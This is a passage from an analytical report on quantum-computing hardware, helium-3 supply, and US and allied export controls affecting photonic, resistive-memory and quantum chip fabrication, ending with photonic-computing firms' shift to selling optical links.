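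Lithography doesn't determine how long the qubits keep their energy either. The best qubit on each imec die typically kept its energy for 75 microseconds, while Fraunhofer's qubits exceeded 200 microseconds with tools at least a generation older. Van Damme and colleagues attribute most of the energy loss in imec's qubits to microscopic defects on the surfaces of the capacitor. Cleaner surfaces and better-controlled oxidation would therefore help these fabs more than a newer scanner.

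### Silicon spin qubits

A silicon spin qubit stores information in the spin of a single electron. Metal or polysilicon gates hold the electron in place with an electric field. The qubit is about 100 nm across, thousands of times smaller than a superconducting one, and the gates that confine neighbouring electrons must be very close together.

*Probing single electrons across 300-mm spin qubit wafers* (Neyens, Zietz and colleagues, 2024) describes devices made at D1, the factory where Intel develops its logic processes. Intel printed the gates in a single pass with EUV, at spacings of 50 to 100 nm. The main test device had gates 60 nm apart, which is finer than the 72 nm that immersion DUV can theoretically print in one exposure. DUV could reach 60 nm with multi-patterning, which SMIC has used to make fins 32 nm apart, so EUV simplifies production of these chips but isn't strictly necessary.

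All 10,208 gates that Intel tested on one wafer worked, and so did 96 percent of the wafer's 232 twelve-qubit arrays. Variation between qubits is a harder problem. Trapped charge and other atomic-scale disorder change the voltage each gate needs to hold exactly one electron, by about 60 millivolts on this wafer, which makes it difficult for many qubits to share a control wire.

imec used to pattern its gates with an electron beam. In *Towards useful quantum computers*, it gives better yield, process control and alignment between layers as its reasons for moving to EUV. In May 2026 it presented a spin qubit device made with High NA EUV, the newest type of scanner, according to The Quantum Insider's *imec Demonstrates Quantum Dot Qubit Device Using High NA EUV* (2026). The smallest gaps between gates were 6 nm, close to the theoretical half-pitch for that machine. France's CEA-Leti manages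 without EUV. *Single-shot in situ readout of a spin qubit unit cell* describes a device with a silicon channel 40 nm wide and gates that CEA-Leti patterned with DUV and an electron beam.

Spin qubits also need unusually pure silicon. Nearly 5 percent of natural silicon is silicon-29, whose nucleus has a spin that disturbs the electron's. In *Industry-compatible silicon spin-qubit unit cells exceeding 99% fidelity*, Steinacker, Dumoulin Stuyck and colleagues (2025) tested four two-qubit devices that the Australian firm Diraq designed and imec made. Every operation was more than 99 percent accurate, and the few remaining silicon-29 atoms were a major source of the errors. The next improvement would come from further purification by isotope suppliers.

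Testing also takes special equipment. Intel's wafer prober, which it developed with the Finnish firms Bluefors and AEM Afore, cools a whole 300 mm wafer to about 1.6 kelvin in two hours. *Cryogenic Systems for Quantum Photonic Technologies* (2026) explains that a wafer prober needs an airlock to keep the main chamber cold while wafers go in and out. Without a prober, a laboratory has to cut up the wafer and cool the devices one at a time.

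### How a dilution refrigerator works

Heat can push a qubit from its lower energy level to its upper one. At 1 kelvin, a 5 GHz qubit would be in the upper level about 44 percent of the time, which makes it useless. At 20 millikelvin, it would be there less than 0.001 percent of the time. Pumping vapour off ordinary liquid helium (helium-4) cools it only to about 1 kelvin, so superconducting qubits need a dilution refrigerator, which also uses the lighter isotope helium-3.

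1. A mechanical cooler that uses ordinary helium brings the inside of the machine to about 4 kelvin.
2. Helium-3 gas enters, passes through heat exchangers, and condenses into a liquid.
3. The liquid reaches the mixing chamber, the coldest part. Below about 0.87 kelvin, a mixture of the two isotopes separates into two layers. Almost pure helium-3 floats on a layer of helium-4 that still contains about 6.6 percent helium-3, however cold it gets.
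4. A pump draws helium-3 out of the lower layer through a warmer chamber called the still, where helium-3 evaporates much more readily than helium-4. More helium-3 crosses from the upper layer to replace it. Crossing the boundary absorbs heat, much as evaporation does, and this cools the mixing chamber to about 10 millikelvin.
5. The pump returns the helium-3 gas to the start.

In the ideal case, the cooling power in watts is

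Q = 84 × n × T²

where n is the flow of helium-3 in moles per second and T is the temperature in kelvin. A flow of a thousandth of a mole per second removes about 34 microwatts at 20 millikelvin. That agrees with the rating of the Bluefors XLD1000sl, which *Helium-3 and Quantum Computing’s Coldest Problem* gives as just over 30 microwatts. The machine holds about 40 litres of helium-3 gas, or 5 grams. At that flow, the entire charge goes around once every half hour, and none of it is used up.

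Bluefors is the leading maker of dilution refrigerators, according to *As helium-3 runs scarce, researchers seek new ways to chill quantum computers* (Savitsky, 2026). Its backer DevCo has just raised €1.1 billion to support its expansion (Bluefors, 2026). Competitors include America's Maybell Quantum and the former refrigerator business of Britain's Oxford Instruments, which agreed in 2025 to sell it to Quantum Design. In China, Origin Quantum and QuantumCTek both offer dilution refrigerators. A refrigerator can cost more than $600,000, but a determined government could buy them or develop its own more easily than it could replace the helium-3 they use.

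### Where helium-3 comes from

Almost all helium-3 comes from tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that decays into helium-3 with a half-life of 12.3 years. The United States collects the gas at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, from the tritium in its nuclear weapons stockpile. Canada extracts it from tritium that builds up in the heavy-water reactors at Darlington, Ontario. Russia was a major source but has been largely shut out of Western markets since 2022. China has two reactors of the Canadian type at Qinshan, so it may be able to produce some of its own. Producers cannot increase output quickly, because only about 5.6 percent of a tritium stock decays each year.

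*Helium-3 and Quantum Computing's Coldest Problem* cites estimates that 22,000 to 30,000 litres of helium-3 are produced each year, while demand is 40,000 to 60,000 litres, with stockpiles covering the difference. Security and nuclear safeguards account for about 80 percent of consumption, mainly for neutron detectors. If refrigerator makers got the remaining fifth of production, they could fill 110 to 150 machines the size of the XLD1000sl each year.

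A shortage of helium-3 has already caused trouble once. After 2001 the United States installed hundreds of radiation monitors that used the gas, and in 2008 the country consumed about 79,000 litres of it. Worldwide demand for cryogenics was only about 4,000 litres a year at the time, according to Physics Today's *US government agencies work to minimize damage due to helium 3 shortfall*.

The price of helium-3 has since risen from $40–85 a litre at US government auctions to $1,900–2,600 a litre in bulk. At $2,500 a litre, a 40-litre charge costs $100,000. Small orders are evidently still possible, since Air Liquide's *Helium-3 He3* advertises cylinders of 0.4 to 5 litres, delivered worldwide in two to four weeks.

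Forecasts of demand for helium-3 vary widely. Supporters of lunar mining have cited 300 to 400 kilograms a year for quantum computing. At 5 grams per refrigerator, 400 kilograms would fill 80,000 refrigerators a year, but the number in use worldwide is in the low thousands. *Helium-3 and Quantum Computing’s Coldest Problem* suggests that such forecasts treat the gas as if it were consumed, like fuel in a fusion reactor.

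Today's helium-3 supply is too small to build many million-qubit superconducting computers unless engineers fit more qubits into each refrigerator, which they probably will. Bluefors designed its KIDE platform, which has three cooling units, for at least 1,000 qubits. If each unit holds 40 litres of helium-3, a million-qubit computer at 1,000 qubits per platform would need 120,000 litres, or four to five years of world production.

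Refrigerator makers are trying to secure more helium-3. Bluefors has agreed to buy up to 10,000 litres a year from 2028 to 2037 from Interlune, an American start-up that plans to mine it on the Moon (The Quantum Insider's *Bluefors Enters Deal to Secure Lunar Helium-3 Supply From Interlune*, 2025). The contract is worth over $300 million, or at least $3,000 a litre if Bluefors buys the full amount. The Quantum Insider's *Maybell Quantum Secures Helium-3 Supply from Interlune for Scalable Cryogenics* reports that Maybell will buy thousands of litres between 2029 and 2035, and that the US Department of Energy has also placed an order.

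In July 2026 Interlune separated helium-3 of 99 percent purity from ordinary helium, and it intends to expand that process before it goes to the Moon, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Редчайший гелий-3 научились извлекать из обычного гелия*. Producing one litre of helium-3 takes 730,000 litres of helium even at 1.37 parts per million, the ratio found in air, and the ratio in most gas wells is lower. Boyle (2026), in *Interlune raises $5M for initiatives that go beyond mining the moon*, reports that Interlune raised $5 million in September, a very small sum for a company that plans to mine the Moon. In October Pulsar Helium (2026) agreed with Lunar Helium-3 Mining to assess whether Pulsar's Topaz gas project in Minnesota could yield helium-3. Neither Interlune nor Pulsar is yet a commercial source of helium-3.

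Magnetic refrigeration may reduce the need for helium-3 sooner. A strong magnetic field lines up the atoms in certain salts or crystals, and the heat this releases flows away. When the field is removed, the atoms become disordered again and absorb heat from their surroundings. In early 2026 researchers kept such a refrigerator below 30 millikelvin continuously, with wiring for five superconducting qubits. The largest processors have hundreds of times as many qubits, and nobody has yet shown that a magnetic refrigerator can remove the heat from a system that size. Diraq has instead operated spin qubits at about 1 kelvin, a temperature that refrigerators can reach with helium-4 and no helium-3.

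Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that the Iran War has cut off about 30 percent of the world's helium-4 supply. A closed refrigerator loses little helium once it is full, so the shortage matters more to fabs, which use helium constantly.

### Lasers for ions and atoms

Trapped-ion and neutral-atom computers don't need dilution refrigerators. Laser light slows the atoms until they are far colder than a dilution refrigerator, while the equipment around them can stay at room temperature. Some makers of trapped-ion computers still cool the trap to a few kelvin to improve the vacuum and reduce electrical noise. Electric fields hold the ions tens of micrometres above a chip whose electrodes are micrometres wide, so very old lithography is good enough to make it. Tightly focused laser beams called optical tweezers hold neutral atoms inside a glass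 vacuum chamber.

The laser's frequency has to match the frequency the atom absorbs very closely. Rubidium, a common choice for neutral-atom quantum computers, absorbs 780 nm light, which oscillates 384 trillion times a second. The atom responds strongly only within about 6 million cycles a second of that frequency, or one part in 60 million. Some qubit operations require the laser's linewidth, or spread of frequencies, to be a thousand cycles a second or less.

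An ordinary laser diode emits a much wider range of wavelengths. Manufacturers narrow it with an external grating or filter that reflects only one colour back into the diode. For the most demanding operations, they also lock the laser to a pair of mirrors held an extremely stable distance apart. Suppliers include Toptica and Menlo Systems in Germany, NKT Photonics in Denmark, Vescent in the United States, MOGLabs in Australia and Precilasers in Shanghai. The market is small and specialised, but no single company or country controls it.

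Each type of atom needs laser light of several colours, some of which are difficult to produce. Ytterbium ions need ultraviolet light at 369 nm, which gradually damages optical parts. IonQ and Quantinuum, the two largest American makers of ion computers, have moved towards barium, which works mostly with visible light. Neutral-atom machines need more laser power. If each optical tweezer, a focused beam that holds one atom, uses 2 milliwatts, 10,000 atoms need 20 watts, and the laser must supply more to cover losses. They also need modulators that split one beam into thousands, and cameras sensitive enough to detect single atoms.

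The 780 nm diodes contain gallium arsenide and many blue and violet ones contain gallium nitride, so China's control of gallium affects these computers too. But each computer needs at most a few dozen diodes, and a laser maker could easily stockpile enough gallium.

Larger ion and atom machines will need more chips for their optics, such as AIM Photonics' waveguides and the light-control chips proposed for neutral atoms. Physics World's *Engineering the unknown* (2026) argues that vacuum and cryogenic equipment must also scale up before quantum devices become useful. The article's sponsor has an interest in that conclusion, but atom machines certainly do lose atoms that collide with stray gas.

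### PsiQuantum and GlobalFoundries

Among quantum computers, photonic ones most resemble the silicon photonics described earlier. GlobalFoundries makes chips for PsiQuantum, a Californian company, on a standard 300 mm line. PsiQuantum's Omega chip combines single-photon sources, silicon nitride waveguides, optical switches that use a barium titanate film, and superconducting detectors. None of these parts needs leading-edge lithography.

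Photons can carry quantum information at room temperature, but the detectors work only when they are superconducting. PsiQuantum puts them on the same chip as everything else, so it has to cool the whole chip to a few kelvin, which helium-4 can do. Canada's Xanadu has used detectors that count photons at about a tenth of a kelvin, colder than helium-4 can reach, so *Helium-3 and Quantum Computing's Coldest Problem* is a little too broad in concluding that photonic machines need no helium-3. In September 2026, Xanadu and Bluefors announced a joint prototype of a cooling system for large photonic machines (Bluefors, 2026).

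Photon loss is the main obstacle to photonic quantum computing. *A manufacturable platform for photonic quantum computing* (PsiQuantum Team, 2024) reports a measured accuracy of 99.98 percent for preparing and reading a qubit and 99.22 percent for the basic operation that joins two qubits, excluding cases in which a photon is lost. A photon that passes through 20 components, each with a loss of 0.1 decibels, has a 37 percent chance of being lost. PsiQuantum therefore needs very large numbers of smoother waveguides and better switches and detectors. The foundry can help with all of these, but not by making transistors smaller.

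### Control electronics and error correction

Every quantum computer depends heavily on conventional chips. Superconducting qubits need precisely shaped microwave pulses and circuits to read the faint signals that come back. For both tasks, many laboratories use AMD chips that combine fast data converters with an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure. TSMC makes these chips on a 16 nm FinFET process, so a mature production line can't produce them.

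Cables now run from the control equipment into the refrigerator. A machine with a million qubits would need far too many cables, so engineers want to put control chips inside. Intel's Horse Ridge, a 22 nm FinFET chip, works at about 4 kelvin. *Spin Readout in a 22 nm Node Integrated Circuit* (2025) reports a further step, reading a spin inside the integrated circuit itself.

Heat limits the use of control chips inside the refrigerator. An XLD1000sl refrigerator provides 30 microwatts of cooling at 20 millikelvin, which is 30 nanowatts per qubit if it holds 1,000 qubits. The 4-kelvin stage can typically remove a watt or two, but control chips have used milliwatts per qubit, so that is enough for only about a thousand qubits. More efficient transistors would increase the number of qubits a refrigerator could hold, which gives quantum computer makers a reason to want newer nodes for their electronics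 even though the qubits don't need them.

Error correction spreads one reliable qubit over many unreliable ones and repeatedly measures some of them for signs of errors. This requires another conventional computer, called a decoder, to work out which errors most likely occurred. In a superconducting machine, a new round of measurements arrives about every microsecond. If the decoder takes longer than that on average to process a round, unprocessed data piles up and the computation stalls.

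IBM reported in November 2025 that it could decode errors in under 480 nanoseconds, and it has run its decoder on AMD's FPGAs. Nvidia sells NVQLink, which connects quantum processors to its GPUs. Those GPUs depend on leading-edge fabs, EUV lithography and high-bandwidth memory.

A decoder may not need HBM, though. If a million-qubit machine measured half its qubits every microsecond, it would produce about 63 GB of data a second, less than 2 percent of the memory bandwidth of a Huawei Ascend 950DT. A decoder's speed of response matters more than its bandwidth, and FPGAs made at 16 or 7 nm respond quickly. Decoding is easier still for ion and atom computers, since their measurements typically take a thousand times as long. A country without EUV could probably build adequate decoders for these machines, provided it had FinFETs.

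Quantum computers therefore have their own chokepoints, and the tightest for superconducting machines is helium-3. Western governments have considerable influence over it, because the United States and Canada produce much of the supply and Finland has the main refrigerator maker. Several of these governments also restrict exports of quantum computers and cryogenic equipment. But these restrictions cover a different technology from AI chips, and no quantum computer can substitute for an AI accelerator today. *Helium-3 and Quantum Computing’s Coldest Problem* reports that the largest superconducting processors have only hundreds to thousands of error-prone qubits, while Van Damme and colleagues expect practical applications to need more than a million.

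## What the export rules say about fabs that make unconventional chips

The United States restricts AI hardware at several points in its production. Entry 3A090 on its export control list covers finished chips and high-bandwidth memory, while entry 3B001 and related entries cover chipmaking tools. Other rules apply to a fab because of what it makes or which company owns it. Most of these rules depend on transistor type, fine lithography or raw speed, so they mostly don't cover the mature production lines that make photonic and resistive-memory chips. They are more likely to cover the electronics packaged with the optics.

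### How the chip rule measures performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) traces the chip rule to October 2022, when the Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, first required licences to send the fastest AI chips to China. The Bureau tightened the thresholds a year later after learning that some chips the rule didn't cover were nearly as good for training AI models.

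The current approach scores a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = TOPS × bit length

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, as corrected in February 2025, the TOPS figure is the theoretical peak when the chip doesn't skip zeros. If the manufacturer advertises a speed, the highest advertised figure counts. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 600 TOPS with 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 TOPS with 16-bit numbers. Performance density is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. A chip needs a licence for China if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

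| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Chips that score below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

The scores below follow from the speeds given in earlier sections. PACE's score assumes that its weights count as 8-bit numbers.

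| Chip | Peak TOPS | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE (photonic) | 2.7 | 8 | 22 |
| SpiNNaker2 (neuromorphic) | 5.8 | 8 | 46 |
| Hermes, fast mode (analog) | 63.1 | 8 | 505 |
| Google TPU, 28 nm (digital) | 92 | 8 | 736 |
| Lightmatter (photonic) | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 |
| Nvidia V100 (digital) | 112 | 16 | 1,792 |
| Dongfang Suanxin DF1000 (digital) | 520 | 16 | 8,320 |
| Nvidia H100 (digital) | 1,980 | 8 | 15,840 |
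| Neurophos T100 (photonic, planned) | 470,000 | 4 | 1,880,000 |

Lightmatter's processor scores well below 1,600, so its density doesn't matter. The V100 scores above 1,600, but its density of 2.2 is too low for any row to apply. EnCharge's analog EN100, at more than 200 TOPS, would score just over 1,600 if that speed is for 8-bit numbers. Even then, the exemption would apply unless EnCharge marketed the chip for data centres.

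The T100 scores about 390 times the main threshold. Even at a quarter of its advertised speed, it would score nearly 100 times the threshold.

### Whether an optical multiplier counts

3A090 covers "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" that meet the thresholds. A photonic chip can be an integrated circuit, because the list includes optical circuits among its examples elsewhere. It is less clear whether multiplications done with light count towards the score.

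On a narrow reading, only digital multiplications count. The T100 does its matrix arithmetic optically, so the whole package might score almost nothing. On a broad reading, one digital unit brings a package under the rule, and every multiplier in the package then counts. The formula supports the broad reading, since it adds up performance over "all processing units" without repeating the word "digital". A note to the entry also supports it by listing neural and in-memory processors among the chips covered, but this isn't conclusive because some in-memory processors are digital.

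The bit length raises a similar problem, because neither light in a waveguide nor the conductance of a phase-change cell has one. The converters do, so a regulator would probably use their precision. Lightmatter's processor would stay below the threshold either way, since counting fewer than 16 bits would only lower its score.

The broad reading seems closer to the rule's purpose, which is to limit computing power whatever device supplies it. A company with a fast optical chip could ask the Bureau for an advisory opinion, and the Bureau could settle the matter for everyone by deleting one word from the rule. The possible gap is therefore not a reliable long-term way around the controls.

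### What counts as chip area

The area used to calculate density includes only "logic dies manufactured with a process node that uses a non-planar transistor architecture", such as FinFETs, so it excludes optical chips and 28 nm control chips. In Lightmatter's processor, only the two 12 nm control chips count. If each is 700 mm², as estimated earlier, the processor's density is about 0.75.

Leaving out the optics can make a hybrid processor look denser than it is. Suppose a future hybrid processor scores 2,000 and has 1,400 mm² of optics and 200 mm² of FinFET electronics. The rule divides the score by the area of the electronics alone, so the density is 10 and the processor needs a licence. If the optics counted too, the density would be 1.25 and it would not need one.

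If the same processor used 28 nm electronics, its applicable area would be zero, so its density would be undefined. The entry doesn't cover that case. The most natural interpretation is that the density thresholds don't apply, which leaves only the limit of 4,800.

That would also exempt most digital chips made on mature lines. At the TPU's density of at least 0.28 TOPS/mm², a maximum-size 28 nm die would score about 1,900, in the range where density decides whether a chip is controlled. Reaching 4,800 would take about 2,150 mm² of this silicon, or three large dies in one package. So the gap in the definition gives photonic chips no advantage over digital chips made on the same line.

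### The foundry rule

A foundry often can't tell how fast a customer's chip will be. Contracts may prevent it from examining the design, and another company may later package several dies together. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that Chinese buyers had used intermediaries and shell companies to evade the controls, and that customers could misstate a chip's performance. An earlier warning sign for foundries was a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but some chips that didn't fit this description were fast enough to need a licence.

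In January 2025, the Bureau therefore based a new rule on facts that foundries and packaging companies can check. They must presume that a logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip if it comes from a 16/14 nm or newer node, or has non-planar transistors. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

- An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip's performance is below the thresholds.
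- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company attests to the same transistor limit.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, with no figure given for 2028. Another paragraph seems to apply the presumption to packages below these limits, which contradicts the rest of the note and is presumably a drafting error.

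Lightmatter's 12 nm control chips fall under the presumption, and their 50 billion transistors exceed even the 2029 limit. The foundry and the packaging company would need Lightmatter, as the designer, to attest that the processor scores only 1,048. Lightmatter could do this if it had approved status or the temporary authorised status. Since April 2026, companies have had to apply for approval to hold the temporary status, and they lose it 180 days after applying. The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, so Lightmatter itself could sell the finished processor based on its actual performance.

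PACE avoids the presumption because its 28 nm control chip has planar transistors. SpiNNaker2 avoids it for the same reason at 22 nm, but a chip made on Intel's 22 nm FinFET process would not.

The transistor limit hardly affects single dies from older FinFET nodes. At the density of Intel's 14 nm Loihi, 30 billion transistors would fill about 860 mm², roughly the largest possible die, so TetraMem's 12 nm in-memory chip should stay well under the limit. But at the density of the TSMC process planned for Nvidia's Rubin chips, 30 billion transistors would fit in 134 mm². If Neurophos builds the T100's electronics on TSMC's newest processes, as its job advertisements suggest, the package would probably exceed the limit and the foundry would have to presume that it needed a licence.

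### High-bandwidth memory and advanced nodes

3A090 also covers HBM, which it defines as memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of the stack or package, whether or not it follows an industry standard. Samsung's HBM4 stack, at 3.3 TB/s, would have to cover more than 1,650 mm² to fall outside the definition. A 51 GB/s LPDDR5 module would exceed the threshold only if it were smaller than about 26 mm², so phone memory remains available to designers who can't get HBM.

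The definition could also cover DRAM made for bonding directly to logic. The DF1000 has a memory bandwidth of 6.4 TB/s, so if its DRAM covers at most 850 mm², the bandwidth density is at least 7.5 GB/s per square millimetre. A Chinese company that bought similar stacks from a foreign supplier would probably face the HBM control, while one that used domestic DRAM would not. If the memory is already in a package whose main function is processing, the performance test for processors applies instead.

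Another definition determines which fabs face the strictest controls. An "advanced-node integrated circuit", defined in section 772.1 of the Export Administration Regulations, is any of the following:

- logic with non-planar transistors or from a 16/14 nm or newer node
- NAND flash, the type used for bulk storage, with at least 128 layers
- DRAM with cells smaller than 0.0026 µm², more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die

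The definition of an advanced-node chip doesn't list resistive or phase-change memory, however dense. A chip that uses either memory meets the definition only if its transistors do, so IBM's 14 nm Hermes qualifies and the Peking University solver, made at 40 nm, does not. Photonic chips without FinFETs also fall outside the definition.

### Tools, fabs and companies

Entry 3B001 covers lithography machines with wavelengths of 193 nm or longer based on whether they can print features of 45 nm or smaller and how accurately they align one layer with the next. Immersion machines meet the size condition, but the dry 193 nm and 248 nm machines that are enough for most photonic chips do not.

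A photonics fab that grows its own germanium photodetectors, or a factory that makes lasers, is more likely to need an American licence for its growth equipment than for its lithography. 3B001 covers many tools for growing crystalline layers of materials other than silicon, including reactors for compounds such as indium phosphide. A resistive-memory line is less exposed to these controls because it adds only thin films to the chip's wiring, although 3B001 also covers some specialised deposition and etching tools.

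Section 744.23 controls what suppliers can send to a fab. A supplier needs a licence, even for an item it could otherwise sell freely, if it knows the item will help produce chips at a Chinese facility that makes advanced-node chips. A separate photonics fab at 45 to 130 nm doesn't meet that condition, but a photonics line might if it shares a facility with a FinFET line.

Suppliers need a licence to send almost anything under US jurisdiction to a company or institution on the Entity List, whichever node the recipient uses. SMIC has been on the list since December 2020, so the restriction applies even to its 180 nm line, which reportedly made Tsinghua University's photonic chip. Licensing has been stricter for equipment that only the most advanced nodes require. In 2023 the Bureau added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced computing chips, and in January 2025 it added 14 more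 in China and two in Singapore.

The foreign direct product rules extend these controls beyond the United States. They can cover an item made abroad if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a plant that depends on them. The Bureau says advanced-node production requires American technology, software and tools, which gives Washington influence over foundries such as TSMC. However, the rules leave foreign foundries largely free to make a slow photonic chip with 28 nm electronics for an unlisted Chinese company.

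A company can therefore buy most of the equipment for a new photonics or resistive-memory line in China, provided that it isn't on an export-restriction list and the line doesn't share a facility with advanced production. The same is true of a new line for 28 nm digital accelerators, except that it would need immersion lithography machines.

### Dutch and Japanese rules

ASML also needs Dutch approval to export some of its machines. The Netherlands, which already barred EUV exports to China, began restricting the more accurate immersion DUV machines in 2023. In September 2024, it extended the licensing requirement to two older models, the 1970i and 1980i. Dry DUV machines remain outside these limits.

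Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls in July 2023, covering cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. Its rules also focus on equipment for advanced chips. Japan's rules matter because two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, make lithography machines, including the older kinds that a photonics line can use. Neither country's rules single out photonic or resistive-memory chips.

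### Quantum items

The United States introduced separate export-control entries for quantum hardware in September 2024. They cover quantum computers with at least 34 working qubits and error rates within limits that depend on the number of qubits. They also cover some control chips for very low temperatures, cryogenic wafer probers and highly purified silicon. Refrigerators need a licence if they can remove at least 600 microwatts at 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours. The Bluefors XLD1000sl would remove about 750 microwatts at 0.1 kelvin, scaled up from its rating at 20 millikelvin, which is enough to meet the threshold. These controls apply mainly to what the equipment can do, so making qubits in an old fab doesn't avoid them.

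### What the MATCH Act would change

A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict equipment for mature lines much more tightly. Lawmakers introduced it on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the original version would have barred exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and restricted five Chinese semiconductor companies by name. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the main targets.

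The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which the bill's sponsor offered in committee, is the most detailed version. It would apply controls to all of China for everything in 3B001 and in 3B002, which covers testing and inspection equipment. It would also control the lithography machines in 3B993.f.1 but drop that entry's condition on alignment accuracy, so the controls would cover essentially all immersion DUV machines. Officials would presumptively deny export licences. Companies would also need a licence to service the machines, including for repairs, spare-part installation, remote diagnosis, software updates and training.

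Existing fabs would be exempt from the countrywide controls if companies based outside China and other countries of concern still owned and operated them. The law would expire after five years.

Allied governments would have 240 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible extension of up to 60 days. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment, for example on the basis that it contains American parts. News reports still give the original bill's deadline of 150 days.

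The substitute would affect photonics most severely at SMIC. It would restrict nearly all American and allied supplies to any facility of certain companies named in an earlier defence law, if they were already under US restrictions at the start of 2026. SMIC is one of the named companies, and a photonics line it runs at 180 nm would face the same presumption of denial as its 7 nm lines. Independent photonics fabs would avoid that rule but would still lose access to immersion machines and to the growth equipment listed in 3B001.

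Even dry lithography might face restrictions. The substitute would require an annual review of equipment that China can't produce in high volume at comparable quality, and it names deep ultraviolet light sources, which dry scanners also use. If the agencies restricted these sources, a photonics line might have trouble replacing the laser in a scanner it already owned.

The restriction on immersion machines would harm electronics more than optics. Chips made at 28 nm, including control chips like PACE's, depend on these machines, and even those that Chinese fabs already own need regular maintenance. A photonic processor could avoid immersion by using control electronics from a 65 nm or older line, but a digital accelerator could also be made on that line. The restriction would favour photonics only if photonic processors lost less performance than digital ones when made with older electronics.

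### Where the bill stands

By July 2026, lawmakers were moving the MATCH Act and two other China measures into the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports Beijing's objections. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

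*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that congressional leaders might release the final package within days. The MATCH Act was not yet law on 5 December, but it has a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final text may differ from the April substitute. One accompanying measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

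The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Its foreign ministry argues that each country should set its own export rules and calls measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, and that Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML's optics, has warned that the measures could disrupt global supply chains.

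China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that a ban would only make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster. He has a financial interest in making this argument, but reports that a Chinese lithography system has entered mass production make it more plausible. Because China is already trying to replace ASML's machines, the ban's effect depends on how long Chinese fabs would have to keep their existing scanners running without ASML's help.

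## Why photonic computing firms now sell optical links

Chinese companies that aren't on an export-restriction list can equip a photonics line fairly freely, so what they make on it depends mostly on what customers will buy. So far customers have mainly bought optical links, which carry data between conventional chips. Several well-funded firms that set out to compute with light now sell links or switches instead. They include Lightmatter and Lightelligence, which built the two large photonic processors of April 2025.

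### From processors to links

Lightmatter started in 2017 as a photonic computing company and presented its Envise processor in 2020. A year later it introduced Passage, a slab of silicon that sits under a group of chips like the interposer in a GPU package but carries signals as light. Moyer reports in *Lightmatter Connects Chiplets Optically* that the company had found in its computing work that the connections between processors were limiting further gains. Passage, which GlobalFoundries makes, converts signals to light and back internally, so the chips on top can use it like ordinary wiring.

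Lightmatter had raised $113 million when Moyer wrote and $850 million by 2024, when it was valued at $4.4 billion. Most of the money therefore came after the company had a link to sell. Its chief executive, Nick Harris, opened his April 2025 article about the photonic processor with a caveat: "Today, the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips". In October 2026 the company showed Passage in a network switch and in a server for AI accelerators (Lightmatter, 2026). Its roadmap puts a full photonic computer at 2030 or later. The same web page lists Envise at 262 trillion operations per watt, but that figure is best ignored because it is more than 300 times what the published processor achieved.

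Lightelligence's published accounts show the change more precisely. The company began with optical computing in 2017, and its first prototype board recognised handwritten digits in 2019. Its 2023 product, OptiHummingbird, was a step towards links because it used light to move data within a processor. The company began selling links between processors in 2024. The table combines figures in millions of yuan from Lightelligence's draft prospectus with half-year results from 张 (2026), in *光互连点燃业绩爆点 曦智科技上半年收入激增284% NPO有望推升盈利中枢*.

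| Period | Links | Computing | Total | Links' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 0% |
| 2024 | 47.0 | 13.2 | 60.2 | 78% |
| 2025 | 84.3 | 22.1 | 106.4 | 79% |
| First half of 2026 | 60.7 | 19.1 | 79.8 | 76% |

Lightelligence had no established optical processor business for links to displace. Its revenue in 2023 was 38.2 million yuan, of which 33.6 million came from technical services, such as consulting and prototypes for early users, and only 4.6 million from products. The company expects links to bring in the great majority of its revenue until 2027.

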